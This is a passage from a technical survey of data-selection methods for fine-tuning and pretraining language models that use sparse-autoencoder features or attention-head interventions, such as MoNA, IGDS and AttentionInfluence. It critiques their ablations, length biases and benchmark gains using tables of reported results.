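Ma and colleagues tried features from seven layers of LLaMA-3-8B. On OpenHermes, layers 16, 20, 24 and 31 averaged between 55.6 and 55.8, layer 26 averaged 54.9, and layer 12 averaged 54.0, which is below DSIR. The published method uses layer 31, which scored highest on the same benchmarks that the main table reports. The average over all seven layers is 55.1, only 0.4 points above DSIR. Choosing layer 31 could inflate the first column of the table, but it was less likely to help with the other pool and models.

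Keeping more features per token raised the GSM8K score from 64.3 with 24 features to 67.9 with 192. The team did not try more than 192. Even selection with 24 features did much better than random selection, which again suggests that recognising maths problems is fairly easy.

Averaging features over tokens had the largest effect. When Ma and colleagues summed the features instead, MoNA chose samples whose lengths were close to those of the target examples, and its average fell from 55.7 to 53.1, below the 53.8 for random selection in the same comparison. That random-selection average is 1.1 points higher than the one in the main results, and Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference. Measured against the higher figure, MoNA's gain on OpenHermes is 1.9 points instead of 3.1.

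Ma and colleagues say that averaging removes the bias toward particular lengths, but the published lengths suggest that it introduces a different one. The average OpenHermes sample has a length of 391, while MoNA's selections averaged 499 for MMLU, 492 for BBH, 404 for MBPP and 633 for GPQA. Only the GSM8K selection was shorter than the OpenHermes average, at 323.

Longer texts could score higher because they have more chances to cover the prototype's features. Suppose the prototype is (1, 1, 1, 1), because it averages many texts. A text with one token might have the features (4, 0, 0, 0), which gives a similarity of 1/7. A text with four tokens, each activating a different feature at a strength of 4, averages to (1, 1, 1, 1) and has a similarity of 1. Longer texts also give the model more to learn from, so the random baseline should match the selected samples in length as well as number.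 Length cannot explain the gain on GSM8K, where MoNA chose shorter samples than average.

### One model's features for another model

Ma and colleagues call MoNA "model-centric" because it describes a sample by what happens inside a model. But the features always come from LLaMA-3-8B, while the models trained on the selected data were LLaMA-3.1-8B, OLMo-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. OLMo-7B was developed by the Allen Institute for AI and pretrained on different data from LLaMA-3-8B, yet it gained 6.2 points over random selection on OpenHermes, twice as much as LLaMA-3.1-8B.

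This is convenient because one SAE can serve many models. It also means the results do not depend on how the trained model processes a sample. The features may simply describe the text well. Repeating the OLMo experiment with an SAE trained on OLMo's own activations would show whether a model's own features have any extra value.

A later method, *TRACE* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), updates the model on the target examples, then measures how much each candidate's neuron activations change. It selects candidates whose changes resemble those of the target examples. Because it measures the effect of training, *TRACE* is closer to influence estimation, although it still compares activations instead of gradients.

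### FineScope

*FineScope* is a related design for making small specialised models. Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues (2025) train their own SAEs on the activations from several layers that respond most to changes in the input. They start from about ten examples of a subject and select similar samples from a mixed pool. Their subsets for science and technology, social sciences, and humanities each had between 2,100 and 2,401 samples. They use these data to prune the parts of the model that matter least for the subject. The smaller model then trains on answers written by a larger one.

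FineScope compares each candidate with every target example and takes the highest cosine similarity, while MoNA compares it with a single average. An average can favor the wrong candidates when a task has several distinct parts. Suppose two target examples have the features (4, 0) and (0, 4), so that their average is (2, 2). A candidate with (4, 0) matches one of the examples exactly, but its Jaccard similarity to the average is 1/3. A candidate with (2, 2) has a similarity of 1, although it matches neither example. MoNA's prototype for TydiQA averages one example from each of nine languages, so it may have this problem. Ma and colleagues chose a single prototype to save computing time.

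Bhattacharyya and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.5 points on maths for pruned models. Their baselines include random data of the same size and the full mixed pool, but not data selected by raw activations. The selected samples also influence the pruning, so a gain over another pipeline could come from keeping better parts of the model as well as from better training data.

### Whether another SAE would find the same features

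Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on LLaMA-3-8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

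MoNA uses an SAE of the same size, for the same model, from the group where Paulo and Belrose work. This SAE also has several properties that were associated with lower agreement in their tests, including the TopK design and many active features per token.

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on more data helps, but slowly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on the Gemma-2-2B model, the share of features that met the strict matching rule rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. A looser test required only that a feature's encoder and decoder directions point to the same counterpart, and 67% of features passed it at 5 million tokens. Some of these pairs had little in common. For example, a feature that responded to cancer and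 other medical topics was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Reconstruction quality was close to the reference well before the features matched, so a good reconstruction score does not show that an SAE has found stable features. The real agreement may be even lower, because two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs began from the same random weights.

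MoNA may tolerate some of this because it never relies on a single feature. If a second SAE finds the same features in a different order, every Jaccard similarity stays the same. The similarities can change if the second SAE divides concepts differently. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for fractions, and another has separate features for fractions in recipes and fractions in algebra. A recipe and an algebra problem would overlap on fractions in the first SAE but not in the second. With thousands of active features, many such differences should roughly cancel out.

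Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a further reason for optimism. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable ones were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency. An average over tokens gives more weight to frequently active features, so stable features probably contribute most of MoNA's score.

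Different SAEs divided roughly the same region of activation space in different ways, so the unstable features were not random either. This would affect cosine similarity less than the Jaccard measure, because cosine similarity does not change when the axes rotate, while the Jaccard measure depends on which axes the SAE learned.

The results by layer offer some indirect evidence, because each layer has its own SAE with its own features, yet four of the seven layers gave almost the same average score. But Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared features that were active more often than the shared ones, so the GPT-2 result may not carry over to LLaMA-3-8B. A direct test would be to train a second SAE from a new random start and count how many samples appear in both selected subsets.

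### Whether SAE features are useful

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the evaluation on 113 classification tasks mentioned in the introduction. They asked whether adding a classifier built on SAE features would help someone who already had several standard classifiers. They also tested small datasets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found no consistent benefit in any of these conditions.

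One of their experiments is closely relevant to MoNA, which combines features from all the tokens in a text. Classifiers that used SAE features from only the last token beat the standard ones on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the standard classifiers could also use all the tokens, through a learned weighting, so much of the apparent benefit had come from using more of the text. *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on document search, reports that adding up SAE features over tokens worked slightly better than taking the highest value, because it preserves evidence from repeated features. MoNA's averages also preserve this evidence.

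Kantamneni and colleagues also found that features can be specific to one language. A feature for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English but did not respond to it in French. Features like this would make MoNA underrate relevant samples in other languages, which matters for a multilingual benchmark like TydiQA.

A more promising result for data selection came from a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to detect ungrammatical text, and it often conflicted with labels that turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, it was considerably more accurate than a standard classifier trained on the original labels, though that classifier could also reveal that the dataset had errors.

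MoNA makes little use of what Peng and colleagues see as the main strength of SAEs, the discovery of unexpected concepts. It compares long lists of numbers, and nobody reads what the features mean. A user could examine the most active features of a prototype to see what the selection favours, and might find that it favours answer format or language instead of subject.

It is also unclear how much an SAE's features depend on training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an SAE's weights at or near random values and trained the rest. These SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions of the features predicted their activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising concepts from a few features. On artificial data with known features, some much rarer than others,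 the TopK design that MoNA uses recovered 43% of the true features, while three other designs recovered 7% to 9%.

The same control would be useful for MoNA. If an SAE with a random encoder selected equally good subsets, the gain would come from turning activations into long, sparse vectors that work well with the Jaccard measure, and the learned concepts would contribute little.

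## Keeping samples that engage parts of the model shown to help (IGDS and AttentionInfluence)

MoNA compares texts with a task across thousands of features without testing whether any of them affects how well the model does the task. IGDS (interpretability-guided data selection) starts with this test. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) strengthen one SAE feature at a time while the model does the task and look for the feature that improves its results most. They then train on the samples that activate this feature most strongly.

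Researchers call such a change to a running model an intervention. *AttentionInfluence* (Hua, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at ByteDance, intervenes in the opposite direction. It disables part of a small model and keeps the texts that the model then predicts much worse.

### How IGDS scores a sample

IGDS reads features only at the last token of the prompt, which is the colon after a word such as "Solution" or "Translation", just before the answer.

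1. Run the model on a small set of task examples and keep the features that are active on most of them, for instance 80%. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, this leaves around 400 candidates for maths out of more than 400,000 features.
2. Let the model answer $M$ validation questions normally. Then repeat this for each candidate feature $f$ with its contribution added a second time to the model's activations $h$. With $a_f(h)$ for the feature's activation and $d_f$ for its decoder direction, the change is $h_{\text{ampl}} = h + a_f(h)\,d_f$.
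3. Compute the feature's causal effect, which is the average change in the task score $P$:

$$\Delta(f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[P_{\text{ampl}}(x_i) - P_{\text{ori}}(x_i)\right]$$

4. Keep the $k$ features with the largest effects as the set $F$. The main experiments use $k = 1$.
5. Score every sample in the pool by the activation of those features at the last prompt token $t^*$, and keep the top half:

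$$S(x) = \sum_{f \in F} a_f(x, t^*)$$

If a model solves 40 of 100 validation problems normally and 52 with a feature amplified, the feature's causal effect is 12 points. The best maths feature in Gemma-2-2B had an effect of this size. The best features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B raised accuracy by only 1.5 and 1.8 points.

With $k = 1$, the score is the activation of one feature at one token. These language models process text from left to right, so this activation cannot depend on the solution that follows the colon. A problem gets the same score whether its solution is correct or wrong, so IGDS selects questions without being able to filter out bad answers.

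### The nine results

Shi and colleagues ran tests on three tasks with three models. The pools held 93,700 maths problems with worked solutions from the OpenR1-Math collection, 12,500 dialogues with summaries, and 10,000 English texts with Chinese translations. They looked for features in each model's instruction-tuned version, which already follows requests, and then fine-tuned the base version, which has only had pretraining.

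The maths score is pass@8 on MATH-500, the share of 500 problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and COMET is a trained model's rating of a translation. Every method kept half the pool. The rival methods chose the samples with the lowest loss, the samples whose instructions help least in predicting the answer (IFD), or a diverse set (ZIP).

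| Task | Model | Before tuning | Full pool | Random half | Best rival half | IGDS half | IGDS against full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (pass@8) | Gemma-2-2B | 11.2 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 | +17.4% |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.8 | +1.8% |
| Maths | Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 | +0.4% |
| Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.450 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.452 | +0.4% |
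| Summaries | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.011 | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.258 | 0.261 | +0.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen3-8B | 0.312 | 0.489 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.490 | +0.2% |
| Translation (COMET) | Gemma-2-2B | 26.92 | 65.93 | 62.92 | 64.19 | 68.14 | +3.4% |
| Translation | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.11 | 77.68 | 70.78 | 76.82 | 78.45 | +1.0% |
| Translation | Qwen3-8B | 81.30 | 82.71 | 82.61 | 82.69 | 83.07 | +0.4% |

IGDS came first in all nine rows. The headline gain of 17.4% is relative. Gemma-2-2B solved 161 of 500 problems after training on the full pool and 189 after training on the selected half, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. The other eight gains over full data range from 0.2% to 3.4%. The two larger models' maths leads of 0.8 and 0.3 points are well within the sampling error of a 500-question test.

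Which training method does better at summarization depends on the measure. On ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.123 with full-data training and 0.119 with the selected samples. On ROUGE-L, which compares longer sequences, Gemma-2-2B scores the same with both.

Full-data training is also an unreliable baseline. *CircuitSeer* (2025), a paper on a related selection method, fine-tuned a different version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 196,000 solutions from the same OpenR1 collection. The model averaged 3.2% on nine maths tests, compared with 14.7% before fine-tuning and 31.1% after fine-tuning on a random tenth of the data. A method can therefore beat full-data training without a good selection rule.

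A random half of the pool is the better comparison. IGDS gained 8.6, 5.0 and 2.4 points over it on maths and 5.2, 7.7 and 0.5 on translation, but at most 0.013 on summaries. In another maths test, with Gemma-2-2B, IGDS beat every rival method and the full pool when keeping 20% or 80% of the data. Shi and colleagues give no error bars. Some of the Qwen3-8B maths scores can't come from a single run of eight attempts per problem, since 61.1% of 500 problems is 305.5, but the paper doesn't describe any averaging.

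### What the ablations isolate

Shi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Maths | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGDS, one feature | 37.8 | 0.452 | 68.14 |
| Three features | 37.2 | 0.447 | 66.81 |
| Five features | 31.8 | 0.435 | 62.83 |
| All frequent features, no causal test | 33.0 | 0.434 | 64.52 |
| Candidates drawn at random | 29.2 | 0.439 | 63.19 |
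| Random half of the samples | 29.2 | 0.439 | 62.92 |

Choosing the candidate features at random gave almost the same results as choosing the samples at random. This is unsurprising because most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so a random feature will usually give nearly every sample a score of zero, leaving nothing to rank.

The results for five features are harder to explain. The maths score fell from 37.8 to 31.8, and the scores for summaries and translation fell slightly below those for random selection. Shi and colleagues suggest that features with smaller effects add noise. But on maths and translation, the five features with the largest effects also did worse than the full list of hundreds of candidates, which had not been filtered by causal effect. If a large causal effect marks a good feature for selecting data, the top five should beat the unfiltered list.

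One possible reason is that the score adds raw activations from different layers. If one feature ranges from 0 to 5 across the pool and another from 0 to 50, the second will largely determine the ranking, even if the first affects the task more. The five maths features come from layers 10, 14, 18, 23 and 24, and activations often grow in later layers. Dividing each feature by its average activation would test this explanation.

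The ablation that removes the causal test also changes the number of features from one to several hundred, so it doesn't isolate the test's effect. A fairer version would select data with a single frequent feature that had no effect on the task score. Without this control, we cannot tell whether the gain comes from the feature's causal effect or from ranking by any one frequent feature. The choice of one feature may also favour IGDS, since that setting scored best on the same tests used for the main results.

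Shi and colleagues offer a different kind of support for the causal account. After fine-tuning, the model trained on IGDS data had both the highest activation of the top maths feature and the best score, and the other methods ranked in roughly the same order on both measures. This is a correlation across a handful of models, and any training that teaches the task well might raise both the score and the feature's activation.

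### Reasoning or answer format

Amplifying the chosen maths feature made Gemma-2-2B use words such as "answer" and "final" more often. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature encodes a meaningful part of the task. The result is also consistent with the feature making the model state an answer in the expected form without improving its reasoning. Grading maths tests depends on finding a final answer, so stating one more reliably can raise the model's score.

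The best evidence for the format reading is that the paper found the same feature important for both translation and maths. Feature 892 in layer 11 had the largest effect of any feature on English-to-Chinese translation, and it was among the five most helpful for maths when Shi and colleagues searched with MATH-500 problems. A feature that helps with both is unlikely to represent mathematical reasoning. A signal that the request has ended and the task should begin would fit better, especially as IGDS measures the feature at the colon before the answer.

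*Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, reached a similar view of translation. It identified features in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B that seem to start the task. Amplifying one of them cut the share of unfaithful outputs, such as text in the wrong language or a refusal, from 19.2% to 10.4% for Chinese. The amplification had similar effects for Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the team found the feature using only Chinese data. It also made the model write introductory labels such as "Translation:" more often, raising the rate from 46% to 77% in Arabic.

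Features that seem to represent reasoning often respond to surface cues. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the features, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The result does not apply directly to IGDS, which picks features by their effect on the score instead of by contrast with other text, but it shows how easily a name like "maths feature" can mislead.

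Shi and colleagues have evidence that their choice of feature is stable. The same feature came first whether they searched with GSM8K, MATH-500 or OpenR1 problems, and three features were in the top five every time, so the result is not a quirk of one dataset. But all three datasets are sets of maths problems, so a feature for announcing an answer would pass this test as easily as one for reasoning. All the searches also used the same SAEs, so they do not show that SAEs trained from another random start would contain the feature.

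Learning the answer format is a more plausible explanation for the intervention's effect than for the gain from selection. Every maths sample in the pool gives its final answer in the same closing sentence, so a random half would teach the format just as well. The selected half must differ in some other way, and it might contain more questions that ask for a single number, as most MATH-500 problems do, or easier questions with shorter solutions that a small model can learn to finish. Shi and colleagues do not describe the selected questions. Counting the test attempts that lacked a readable final answer, and comparing accuracy on the rest, would show how much of the gain comes from format.

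### Why the gains differ between models

Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to the quality of the SAEs. For Gemma-2-2B, they used Google's published SAEs, which cover all 26 layers. No SAEs were available for Qwen3-8B, so they trained their own, which took about seven days per layer on one graphics card. They covered only layers 12 to 18 out of 36, and they suspect that this partial coverage is the main reason for the small gains on Qwen3-8B.

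Their own intervention results fit this account poorly. The best translation feature in Qwen3-8B raised COMET by 8.3 points, more than the best feature in Llama-3.1-8B (5.0) or Gemma-2-2B (1.1). The partial set of SAEs therefore included a powerful feature, yet selecting data with it gained less than half a point over random selection. Llama-3.1-8B had SAEs for every layer, but its gains over full data were also small.

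A simpler explanation is that Qwen3-8B had less to learn. Its base version already scored 81.3 on translation, and training on the full pool added only 1.4 points. The base version of Gemma-2-2B scored 26.9, so low that it probably often failed to translate at all, which left much more room for a selection method to make a difference.

### Keeping the samples that activate the feature least

Wu and colleagues also used their translation features to select data, but they kept the samples with the *lowest* activation. They reason that the model has failed to recognise these samples as translation tasks and so has the most to learn from them. They started with 100,000 English–Chinese pairs and selected low-activation samples from those with high-quality translations. The table gives results for 20,000 selected pairs, except for Gemma-2-9B, which used 50,000 pairs selected with features from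 the smaller Gemma model.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B: COMET | Gemma-2-2B: unfaithful | Gemma-2-9B: COMET | Gemma-2-9B: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.49 | 3.62% | 85.36 | 4.21% |
| High quality | 83.32 | 2.12% | 84.17 | 4.97% |
| High quality and high loss | 82.14 | 4.32% | 83.38 | 8.51% |
| High quality and low activation | 83.37 | 0.90% | 86.48 | 0.60% |

For Gemma-2-2B, the quality filter produced almost all of the gain in COMET. Also selecting for low activation added only 0.05 points, but it more than halved the unfaithful outputs. The features did not transfer to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the quality filter alone did slightly better.

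IGDS and this method therefore apply opposite rules to the same task and model family, and both beat random selection. Both rules could be right because the starting models were trained differently. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models, which usually translate when asked, so training on the exceptions may repair a specific weakness. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned base models that had not learned to follow translation requests, and clear examples may be more useful at that stage.

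The direction of the ranking may also matter less than either paper assumes. Neither paper tested the reverse of its own rule, which would need only one more training run per model. If the least active half did as well as the most active half, the explanation for IGDS would fail even though its scores were correct.

### How AttentionInfluence finds the heads

AttentionInfluence uses attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and takes most of its information from the tokens with the largest weights. Some heads, called retrieval heads, specialise in finding earlier text so that the model can copy it. Earlier research had also linked these heads to reasoning.

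Hua and colleagues looked for retrieval heads in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 800 artificial lookup tasks. Each task contained a long list that paired random 32-character keys with sentences from the web. After three worked examples, the model had to output the sentence paired with a given key. They counted a token as copied by a head if the model output that token while the head gave its largest weight to the same token in the original sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence it copied this way, and the method selects the 5% of heads with the highest average scores.

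To disable these heads, Hua and colleagues made each one spread its weight evenly over all the tokens, so that it could no longer pick anything out. They then measured the average loss per token on every text with the intact model ($L_{\text{base}}$) and with the disabled heads ($L_{\text{masked}}$):

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{masked}} - L_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{base}}}$$

A text whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.5 scores 0.25, while one whose loss rises by less, from 0.5 to 0.8, scores 0.6. The score therefore favours texts that the intact model predicts well. Typical losses differ between web pages, maths and code, so the method compares texts only with others of the same type.

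These heads were chosen because they copy, so a text that repeats long names, formulas or phrases should score high whether or not it contains any reasoning. Such text is easy to predict with the heads working and harder to predict without them. Hua and colleagues, however, interpret a high score as a sign that a text is rich in reasoning.

### Pretraining with the selected text

The pool was SmolLM-Corpus, which contains 241 billion tokens, mostly from educational web pages. The top 20% of its texts contained 73.1 billion tokens, or 30% of the total, so the selected texts were longer than average. Hua and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on one trillion tokens drawn from the whole corpus plus a second copy of the selected text. The baseline was the same model trained on the corpus alone.

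The method therefore removed no texts and only changed how often the model trained on each one. If the mixture was sampled evenly, the model trained on each selected text about 6.4 times and each of the others about 3.2 times, while the baseline model trained on every text about 4.1 times.

| Benchmark | Corpus alone | With selected text repeated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.0 | 26.6 | +3.5 |
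| GSM8K (school maths) | 21.0 | 23.7 | +2.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 19.4 | 22.0 | +2.7 |
| AGIEval (exams) | 24.5 | 26.3 | +1.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 9.0 | 10.8 | +1.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.1 | 51.5 | +1.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 35.4 | 36.2 | +0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24.8 | 24.3 | −0.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.6 | 79.5 | −1.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 48.0 | 46.6 | −1.4 |
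| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 70.2 | 68.0 | −2.2 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 44.5 | 45.3 | +0.8 |

The abstract highlights gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points on five benchmarks. Across all 19 benchmarks, 13 scores rose and six fell. The losses were mostly on common-sense questions, plausibly because the model trained on more maths and code. The average gain fell from 1.25 points after 746 billion tokens to 0.75 by the end of training. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the model having seen the small corpus several times by then.

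The experiment had no arm that repeated a random fifth of the corpus. This matters less here than in other studies, because repeating random texts leaves the mix of content the same, so the baseline already approximates such an arm. The lack of a control for length matters more. The selected maths texts averaged about 2,260 tokens, compared with 1,020 for those chosen by a classifier of educational value. Repeating long maths and code files increases their share of the training tokens, and that alone could help with maths and programming.

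Hua and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge whether the selected texts contained reasoning. It found reasoning in 88% of the maths texts the method chose and 52% of those the classifier chose. For code, the figures were 87% and 76%. But the classifier did slightly better on web pages (52% against 49%) and synthetic textbooks (87% against 80%), which together make up 93% of the corpus. The claim that the method finds more reasoning therefore holds only for the remaining 7%.

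Selecting with a seven-billion-parameter model raised the final average from 45.3 to 45.6. This selector preferred even longer texts, averaging 5,550 tokens in the maths part.

### What the disabled heads do

Hua and colleagues checked that the heads matter by disabling them and running the small model on the benchmarks. As a control, they disabled other heads chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Intact model | Other heads disabled | Retrieval heads disabled |
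|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.2 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| BBH | 31.7 | 30.1 | 4.3 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 23.4 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 42.6 | 41.7 | 30.9 |
| HumanEval | 17.1 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.2 | 55.2 | 54.9 |

AttentionInfluence describes a "mirror effect", in which the benchmarks whose scores drop most when retrieval heads are disabled also gain most from the selected data. The pattern is loose. BBH lost nearly all of its score when the heads were disabled but gained only 0.9 points from the data, and DROP lost half and gained 0.4. HumanEval had the largest gain, yet disabling retrieval heads lowered its score barely more than disabling other heads did.

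The paper's standard setup also gives the model no worked examples on HumanEval, but three to five on the other benchmarks. Retrieval heads let a model pick up a pattern from examples, and without them its accuracy on a classification task that depends on many examples fell from 41% to almost zero. So scores on GSM8K and BBH may have collapsed partly because the model could no longer copy the expected answer format. IGDS has the same problem, because its benchmark scores don't separate reasoning from following the format either.

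Hua and colleagues used disabling random heads as a control on the benchmarks, but they did not score the corpus with random heads disabled and train on the selected text. That experiment would show whether retrieval heads are needed to find good text.

### Later methods based on attention heads

In *AIR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same score to fine-tuning and included some of the missing controls. They used Qwen2.5-7B to rank 59,000 problems with step-by-step solutions, and trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 of them. The selected set kept the same mix of subjects as s1K, a set of 1,000 problems chosen partly by hand.

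| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Longest 1,000 | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| AIR 1,000 | 50.0 | 90.8 | 55.0 | 65.3 |
| s1K | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 | 68.1 |

Selecting data with AIR beat selecting the longest solutions by 4.2 points on average, but the whole lead comes from AIME 2024, where AIR solved 15 of the 30 problems and the length rule solved 10. On GPQA, the length rule got nine more of the 198 questions right. When Liu and colleagues replaced the solutions with better ones from another model, AIR averaged 67.1 over four tests and random selection averaged 60.0, but they did not repeat the comparison with the length rule.

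They also used the score to choose a fifth of the steps in each solution for extra weight. This averaged 76.0, compared with 73.8 when the steps were chosen by entropy and 70.8 when they were chosen at random. Entropy alone therefore gave most of the gain over random choice.

CircuitSeer chooses attention heads by disabling each one in turn, rather than by using a copying test, and keeps those whose removal increases the model's loss on a set of maths problems. It then scores a problem by how unevenly those heads distribute their attention over its tokens. The printed formula cannot have produced the results, because it sums the attention weights that each token gives out, which always total 1, so every problem would score zero. The description suggests that the formula should sum the attention each token receives.

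Training on the tenth of the data chosen this way beat training on a random tenth on all four models tested, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Compared with training on the full data, it scored 1.4 points higher on one Qwen model and 1.2 points lower on another. On the smallest Llama model, the average score was 12.7 with the selected tenth and 25.6 with the full data.

### Two uses of intervention

IGDS uses interventions to choose which feature to track, then observes that feature on the samples in the pool without intervening. Its causal evidence therefore covers only the feature's average effect on answers to validation questions. By contrast, AttentionInfluence picks the heads by observing them on a copying task, then intervenes on every text in the pool, so each text's score comes from an intervention run on that text.

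This makes AttentionInfluence's measurement more direct, since a high score means that the model needed those heads to predict the text. With IGDS, a feature can be active on a sample without affecting how the model handles it. But IGDS chooses features based on the task the user cares about, while AttentionInfluence assumes that heads for copying are also heads for reasoning.

The two methods also need different amounts of compute. AttentionInfluence runs the small model twice over every text, while IGDS needs one pass over the pool. Shi and colleagues report that IGDS takes 2.5 hours for maths on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.0 hours for ranking by loss, but their explanation of that figure covers only the scoring pass. Finding the feature also requires generating a full set of answers for every candidate feature, though only once per model and task.

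Like Grad-CAM, neither intervention estimates how training on a sample would change the model. A model that relies heavily on its retrieval heads for a text may already handle that text well and have little left to learn from it.

Some methods define their scores in terms of intervention but gain nothing from it. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* defines a neuron's impact as the change in a layer's output when the neuron is switched off. In the layers it uses, this change equals the size of the neuron's activation, so ranking neurons by impact is the same as ranking them by activation. The paper does include the kind of controls that AttentionInfluence lacks. Models with 1.2 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens each, chosen from the same pool of 150 billion. Compared with random selection, the neuron method gained 4.9 points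 and a rule based on ordinary embeddings gained 3.9, so looking at individual neurons added only one point.

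## Selecting samples that add new features to the set (SAE-GreedSelect and later work)

IGDS and AttentionInfluence score every sample separately, so they can fill a training set with near-copies of one good example. In work presented at an ICML workshop in July 2025, Yang and colleagues at Meta instead keep a running list of the SAE features that the chosen samples have activated, and compare each new sample with that list. They are selecting data for general instruction tuning and have no target task to match, so they want a few thousand samples that cover as many features as possible.

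### The two selection rules

The team trained an SAE with 131,072 features on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A feature counts as active on a sample only if its activation exceeds 10. Each sample $q$ is represented by $T_q$, the set of its active features, without their activation strengths.

Both rules go through the pool from the longest instruction to the shortest and build up a set $S$ of covered features. SAE-GreedSelect keeps a sample if it adds at least one feature to $S$:

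$$|S \cup T_q| > |S|$$

SAE-SimScale, meant for larger subsets, keeps a sample if its overlap with the covered set is low enough:

$$\frac{|S \cap T_q|}{|S|} < 0.8$$

If a rule reaches the end of the pool before filling the budget, it empties $S$ and starts again with the leftover samples. The table shows SAE-GreedSelect applied to five invented samples.

| Sample | Instruction length | Active features | New features | Decision |
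|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 words | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Keep |
| B | 45 words | 2, 3, 5 | 5 | Keep |
| C | 30 words | 1, 3, 5 | none | Skip |
| D | 20 words | 2, 6 | 6 | Keep |
| E | 10 words | 1 | none | Skip |

With a budget of three, the rule picks A, B and D. With a budget of four, it needs a second pass, where it picks C because C is the longest sample left, even though C adds no new features. A sample needs only one new feature to be picked on the first pass, so B qualifies just as A does. A stricter greedy method would search the whole pool at every step for the sample with the most new features, which takes far more computation.

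SAE-SimScale keeps all five samples, even though C and E add no new features. The overlaps of B, C, D and E with the covered set are 2/4, 3/5, 1/5 and 1/6, all below the 0.8 threshold. The formula divides by the size of the covered set, which grows during a pass, so a sample with 100 active features can't be rejected once the set holds more than 125. After the first few samples, the printed rule should accept nearly everything in order of length, which amounts to picking the longest instructions. Dividing by the sample's own number of features would measure redundancy properly, and the code may well do that.

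### Results on IFEval

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on subsets of two datasets, Alpaca (52,000 samples) and WizardLM (70,000 samples with more complex instructions). They tested the models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. The table shows strict prompt-level accuracy, the percentage of prompts for which the answer followed every instruction. Of the other methods, #InsTag adds samples whose instructions express a new kind of intention, and Repr Filter adds samples whose embeddings are not too close to those of samples already chosen.

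| Selection | Alpaca, 1,000 | Alpaca, 3,000 | Alpaca, 5,000 | WizardLM, 1,000 | WizardLM, 3,000 | WizardLM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest instructions | 18.3 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 23.5 | 28.3 | 31.6 |
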